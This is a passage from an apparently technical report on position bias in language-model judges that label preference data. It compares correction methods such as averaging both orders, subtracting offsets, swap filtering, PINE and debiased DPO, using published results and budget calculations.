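Liu and colleagues tested the formula on real judges. They estimated position effects on 594 prompts, then used 198 others to measure how strongly each judge responded to quality, with and without a term for position. Across 15 judges, the ratio of the two measurements was on average within 3 percent of the prediction. Averaging judgments from both orders left Llama-4-Scout with 54 percent of the sensitivity to quality measured with the position term, and gemma-3n-E4B with 71 percent.

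If one judge labels everything, a developer can mostly undo the compression by tuning $\beta$. The compression matters more when several judges label different kinds of prompts. Suppose two judges have the same content preferences, but one has no offset and labels the coding prompts, while the other has an offset of 2 and labels the writing prompts. The reward model would learn gaps less than half as large for writing as for coding, solely because of the offset.

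Compression can also lead a developer to drop a usable judge. On the UltraFeedback dataset, Mixtral-8x7B looked like the second least sensitive of 20 judges until Liu and colleagues added a position term, which moved it up to 15th. But a position term can't recover a content preference when a judge's verdicts contain almost none. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99 percent of swapped comparisons on another dataset, and its estimated sensitivity on the held-out prompts was zero even with a position term.

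### Removing the offset from the log-odds

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities removes a constant offset without compressing the margin, but if one response gains more than the other from going first, half of that difference remains. The method requires token probabilities and works badly when they are extreme. Suppose a judge reasons before answering and picks the first slot both times, with a probability of 0.999 when response $a$ is there and 0.99 when response $c$ is. Averaging the probabilities gives $a$ 0.50, a sensible label for a verdict that depended on order, while averaging the log-odds gives it 0.76. That preference comes entirely from the difference between 99.9 and 99 percent, which may mean very little once the judge has committed to an answer.

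A developer who has only the judge's written verdicts can still combine them, but loses information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) distinguishes between merging the two runs' probabilities before taking a verdict and merging the two verdicts afterward. For the etiquette pair, merging the probabilities gives the handshake answer a narrow win, while merging the verdicts gives a tie.

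Subtracting the offset needs only one judgment per pair. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) replaces the judge's probability $p$ for the first slot with

$$\frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p + 1 - p}$$

and chooses $\alpha$ so that each slot wins half the time overall. This adds $\log\alpha$ to every log-odds, so it is the same as subtracting one constant offset. In the etiquette example, $\alpha$ would be about 0.53, which turns 0.60 into 0.44. The correction assumes that each slot deserves to win half the time. If a stronger model's responses usually go first, it would remove part of their real advantage. It also leaves any part of the offset that varies between prompts.

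For hard labels, a developer could add the offset $b$ to the reward model's loss and learn it along with the rewards. The predicted chance that the response in the first slot wins would then be $\sigma(r_1-r_2+b)$. After training, the developer would drop $b$ and keep the rewards. Liu and colleagues use a similar term for ranking models, and it lowered the error of held-out predictions by 14 to 23 percent on four datasets. This correction requires a record of which response the judge saw first. Preference datasets often store only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, so a developer can't correct those labels later.

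### Discarding disagreements or calling them ties

Discarding pairs whose verdict changes when the responses are swapped removes noise, but it also removes most of the close pairs. The reward model then trains mainly on clear wins and gets little direct evidence about small differences. Labeling those pairs as ties, with a value of 0.50, keeps them in the data. That label is reasonable when the two responses are close in quality, but wrong when they differ noticeably and the verdict changed because the judge has a strong position bias.

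*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) applies the filter to individual criteria within a judgment instead of whole pairs. The system predicts which of two pieces of code a person would prefer. A language model first writes criteria for the task, such as how clearly a program displays its output. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, then compares the two responses on each criterion, answering A, B, tie or insufficient evidence. It repeats each comparison with the responses swapped, and the filter drops a criterion if the verdicts disagree. A final judgment uses the remaining criteria, so the pair stays in the data.

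The filter dropped 25,464 criterion judgments, about 34 percent of the total, and 92.9 percent of the pairs lost at least one. The paper doesn't explain why the overall pool shrank by only 26 percent.

| Criterion verdicts | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 75,177 | 55,511 |
| A | 44.4% | 40.3% |
| B | 31.5% | 42.0% |
| Tie | 24.1% | 17.7% |

When these shares are converted to counts, A verdicts fell by about a third and ties by almost half, while B verdicts fell by only about 2 percent. A constant preference for the first slot would produce this pattern, because a response that wins from the less favored slot should also win from the favored one. The drawback is the loss of ties, many of which were probably close calls that became narrow wins in the other order.

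The new balance between A and B doesn't show that the judgments improved, because requiring agreement across both orders would remove most of the slot preference from any judge's verdicts. Agreement with human preferences is a better test, and adding the filter raised it from 63.6 to 64.6 percent. That is a gain of about 38 pairs out of 3,785, so chance could explain some of it. Li and colleagues used the system to predict preferences and did not train a reward model or policy on its verdicts.

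### How to spend a fixed number of judge calls

Judging every pair twice halves the number of pairs that the same budget covers. The comparison below is this report's own calculation, not a published result.

Suppose a developer can afford $2N$ judge calls and new responses cost almost nothing. The developer could judge $2N$ pairs once each, with the responses in random order, or judge $N$ pairs in both orders and discard the pairs where the two verdicts differ. As before, $q$ is the share of pairs decided by response order, and $\delta$ is the weak signal in the judge's other labels.

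With single judgments, the order-decided pairs shrink the signal to $(1-q)\delta$, and there are $2N$ labels. With double judgments, the signal is the full $\delta$, but only $(1-q)N$ labels remain. The information in a set of labels is proportional to the number of labels times the square of the signal. Dividing by the information in $N$ clean labels gives

$$\text{single: } 2(1-q)^2, \qquad \text{double: } 1-q.$$

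Double judgments win only if $q$ is above one half.

| Order-decided pairs | Single judgments, $2N$ pairs | Double judgments, $N$ pairs | Single judgments, $N$ pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.34 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 56% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The 18 percent rate is for Lee and colleagues' largest judge, PaLM 2 L, and the 56 percent rate is for their smallest. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same slot twice on roughly 80 percent of news summary pairs. With a judge like PaLM 2 L, a developer who has plenty of prompts would gain more from labeling new pairs than from judging the same pairs again in the reverse order.

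The last column applies when the dataset is fixed, as Lee and colleagues' was. There are no new pairs to spend calls on, so a second reading always adds information. More generally, if producing a pair costs as much as $c$ judge calls, double judgments win when

$$q > \frac{1}{2+c}.$$

If generating a pair of responses costs as much as two judge calls, the threshold falls from 50 to 25 percent. It also falls when the signal is strong. If clean labels favored a good feature 90 percent of the time, the threshold would be about 19 percent even if the responses were free.

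Keeping the disagreements as ties gives the same result as discarding them. The ties multiply both the average signal and the variance by $1-q$, which leaves a fraction $1-q$ of the information.

Subtracting a constant offset from single readings would score 2 for any $q$, better than either option, because every pair would keep its full content signal. This requires accurate token probabilities and an offset that is in fact constant. A developer can check both $q$ and the offset before choosing. A swap test on 400 pairs estimates $q$ to within about 5 percentage points.

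### Scoring one response at a time

A judge that scores responses one at a time can't favor a response for its position, but the order of other items in the prompt can still affect the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with rubrics that describe each score from 1 to 5. Six open-weight judges scored each response with the descriptions in ten different orders, so that every score appeared in every position twice. A judge unaffected by order would pick each position 20 percent of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral.

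Averaging scores over the ten orders, instead of using only the usual order, changed which of four responses ranked first on 15 to 41 percent of prompts across all six judges. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, the range was 21 to 38 percent, depending on the dataset. Some of these changes may involve tied scores. With a fixed order and no sampling randomness, a judge gives a response nearly the same whole-number score on every run, so several responses can share the top score until averaging separates them.

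The changes in ranking show that the effect of rubric order varies between responses, so rubric order could change which response a policy learns to produce.

When a judge scores several criteria at once, a criterion's score can also depend on its place in the list. This happened in 58 of 60 tests, and in one case the criterion's average score moved by 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left the bias almost unchanged, while adding two worked reference points to the prompt cut it by about a third. Averaging over different orders worked better. Three orders gave 70 percent of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders achieved, and five gave 87 percent. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8 percent. Randomly chosen orders did about as well as carefully balanced ones. With three orders per response, scoring a pair takes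 six judge calls, compared with two for a pairwise judge that reads both orders.

### Training a judge to be consistent

Developers who train their own judge can try to reduce its position bias before it labels anything. Simply including each pair in both orders treats the two versions as unrelated examples. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, a judge for reasoning problems from Salesforce, instead linked them during reinforcement learning. They modified GRPO as follows:

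1. Take a pair in which one response is known to be correct and the other incorrect.
2. Write the judge's prompt in both orders and sample 16 critiques and verdicts from each.
3. Give each output 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, then add 0.5 for correct formatting or subtract 0.5 for incorrect formatting.
4. Compare each output's reward with the average of all 32, and separately with the average of the 16 from the same order. Divide each difference by the corresponding standard deviation and add the two results to get the advantage.
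5. Update the judge, using for each output the order in which it saw the responses.

Suppose a judge favors the first slot. It gets 14 of 16 verdicts right when the correct response comes first but only 6 of 16 when it comes second, and all its outputs have the right format. A correct verdict then has an advantage of 1.15 in the first case and 2.07 in the second, so training reinforces correct verdicts more strongly when they go against the judge's slot preference.

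Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained on about 10,000 pairs and compared their method with simpler ways of handling order. A verdict counts as accurate here only if the judge is right in both orders.

| Training method | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Starting judge, CompassJudger-7B | 49.1% | 68.9% |
| GRPO, correct response first in half the pairs | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, every pair in both orders, same training time | 51.1% | 76.0% |
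| GRPO, every pair in both orders, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% |
| New method, without the comparison within each order | 49.1% | 69.4% |
| New method | 56.9% | 81.1% |

JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the differences between methods are uncertain, but the new method also did best on a second benchmark with 1,483 pairs.

Label quality improved less than the accuracy gain suggests. Training made the judge consistent on more pairs, but among the pairs it decided consistently, it was right on 71 percent before training and 70 percent after. The share of all pairs that it got wrong in both orders rose from 19.7 to 24.3 percent. Averaging the two orders would have given many of the pairs decided by order a label near 0.5, whereas a consistent mistake passes a swap test and enters the training data as a clear win for the worse response. If a pair decided by order counts as half right,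 the judge improved by only 1.6 points, from 64.7 to 66.3 percent.

Training on reasoning problems also lowered the judge's accuracy on a test of helpfulness and safety from 83.3 to 77.8 percent, though its accuracy on summaries rose slightly.

*J1*, from Meta, uses a stricter reward, giving the judge 1 point only if its verdicts in both orders are correct. The training set has 22,000 pairs built to have a known winner, for example by having a model answer a distorted version of the user's request to produce the worse response. The share of JudgeBench pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 48.6 to 60.0 percent for the 70-billion-parameter judge and from 32.3 to 42.0 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one. *J1* also used the same pairs to train a judge that scores responses singly. It is rewarded for giving the better response the higher score, so it learns from comparisons without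 reading two responses together.

These methods need pairs with a known winner, which are easy to produce for mathematics and harder for questions such as the one about etiquette. Once trained, the judge can label pairs in a single order with no extra computation, although some position bias remains.

### Changing how the judge reads

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PINE, a method that changes the judge's computation so that response order cannot affect its output. PINE needs no training.

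Position bias can enter a language model through attention, the step in which the model draws on other tokens to process the current one. Standard models allow each token to draw only on earlier tokens, so the second response can draw on the first but not the other way around. The model also encodes how far apart two tokens are, which treats nearby text differently from distant text. PINE changes both features:

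- Tokens in each response can draw on the other response. Within a response, the usual left-to-right rule still applies, so word order keeps its meaning.
- The model ignores the original order of the responses when it assigns positions. While it processes a response, it treats that response as the last one. For text after both responses, it measures how strongly each response attracts attention without any position information, then places the more relevant one closer.

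The proof that order no longer matters goes layer by layer. The model's initial representation of each response doesn't depend on which came first. If a layer's inputs don't depend on order, PINE's attention step ensures that its outputs don't either, so the same holds for every later layer. The judge must therefore choose the same response in both orders.

PINE removes the effect of the responses' order but not of their names. If one response is called "Assistant A" wherever it appears, a judge biased toward that name, as Claude-v1 was, could still favor that response.

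Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known better response:

| Judge | All pairs, random order | All pairs, PINE | Reasoning pairs, random order | Reasoning pairs, PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.0% | 77.4% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 72.8% | 71.8% | 68.2% | 69.0% |

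Averaging over both orders achieves part of this gain without changing the model. With averaging, Llama-3-8B scored 65.9 percent on all pairs, 0.8 points below PINE, and 69.0 percent on the reasoning pairs, 4.4 points below. The published version of PINE takes about twice as long as an ordinary judgment, which is about as long as judging both orders. PINE also requires access to the model's internal computation, so it cannot be used with judges available only through a company's interface.

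Removing one bias this way can introduce another. An early version of PINE added up the attention each response received instead of averaging it over the response's length. Longer responses then counted as more relevant, and Wang and colleagues found that length bias had replaced the judge's position bias.

### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Human labels can reveal errors that swapping the responses cannot, including length bias and unequal gains from going first. Xia and colleagues use a small set of them to correct the DPO loss. Their method, debiased DPO, needs $N$ pairs with AI labels and $n$ pairs with both an AI label and a human one. If $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one pair, the corrected loss is

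$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labeled}} \ell(\text{AI}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both labels}} w_i\big[\ell(\text{AI})-\ell(\text{human})\big].$$

The formula subtracts the second sum, which estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for differences between the models that wrote the two sets of responses, and equals 1 if the same model wrote both. The AI terms then cancel on average and leave the loss for human labels, whatever caused the judge's errors.

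Pairs on which the judge and the person agree add nothing to the correction. Where they disagree, the bracket reduces to the policy's implied reward gap between the two responses, and training pushes that gap toward the human choice. The push doesn't weaken as the gap grows, so a very flexible policy could overfit individual human labels. Xia and colleagues' guarantee avoids this by assuming that the set of possible policies has limited complexity. Their bound on the remaining error includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore halves the number of labels needed to keep that term the same.

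In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated AI labels by flipping 40 percent of the original labels at random, then restored the correct label for 20 percent of the pairs. They compared debiased DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the mixed labels and with DPO trained on fully correct labels. In a further experiment on dialogue, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, provided the AI labels, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, provided labels in place of human annotators. The two models agreed on 62 percent of pairs.

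| Task | Measure | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Wins against the starting model | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | Wins against reference summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | Wins against reference replies | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a small model | Wins against reference replies | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

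The last three rows use a sampling temperature of 0.1. Debiased DPO recovered most of the loss in every case. But the comparison doesn't include a policy trained only on the 20 percent of pairs with correct labels, so we can't tell how much the AI labels contributed after the correction.

None of these experiments varied response order. Flipping 40 percent of labels at random resembles using a judge that chooses by position in 80 percent of pairs when response order is randomized. However, order effects are concentrated in close pairs, while random flips are not. The small model's labels may have included real position bias, but Xia and colleagues didn't measure it. Human labels can also contain position bias. If people and the judge read each pair in the same order and both favor the second response, the correction would not remove the error they share.

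A developer can measure a constant offset by swapping the order of the responses, without any human labels. Cai and colleagues therefore first estimate the order effect from the judges' comparisons, then use a limited number of human comparisons to bring the corrected judgments closer to human preferences. Their method produces rankings, but the same two steps would suit training data, because human labels are expensive and the order correction is likely to leave errors that only people can detect.
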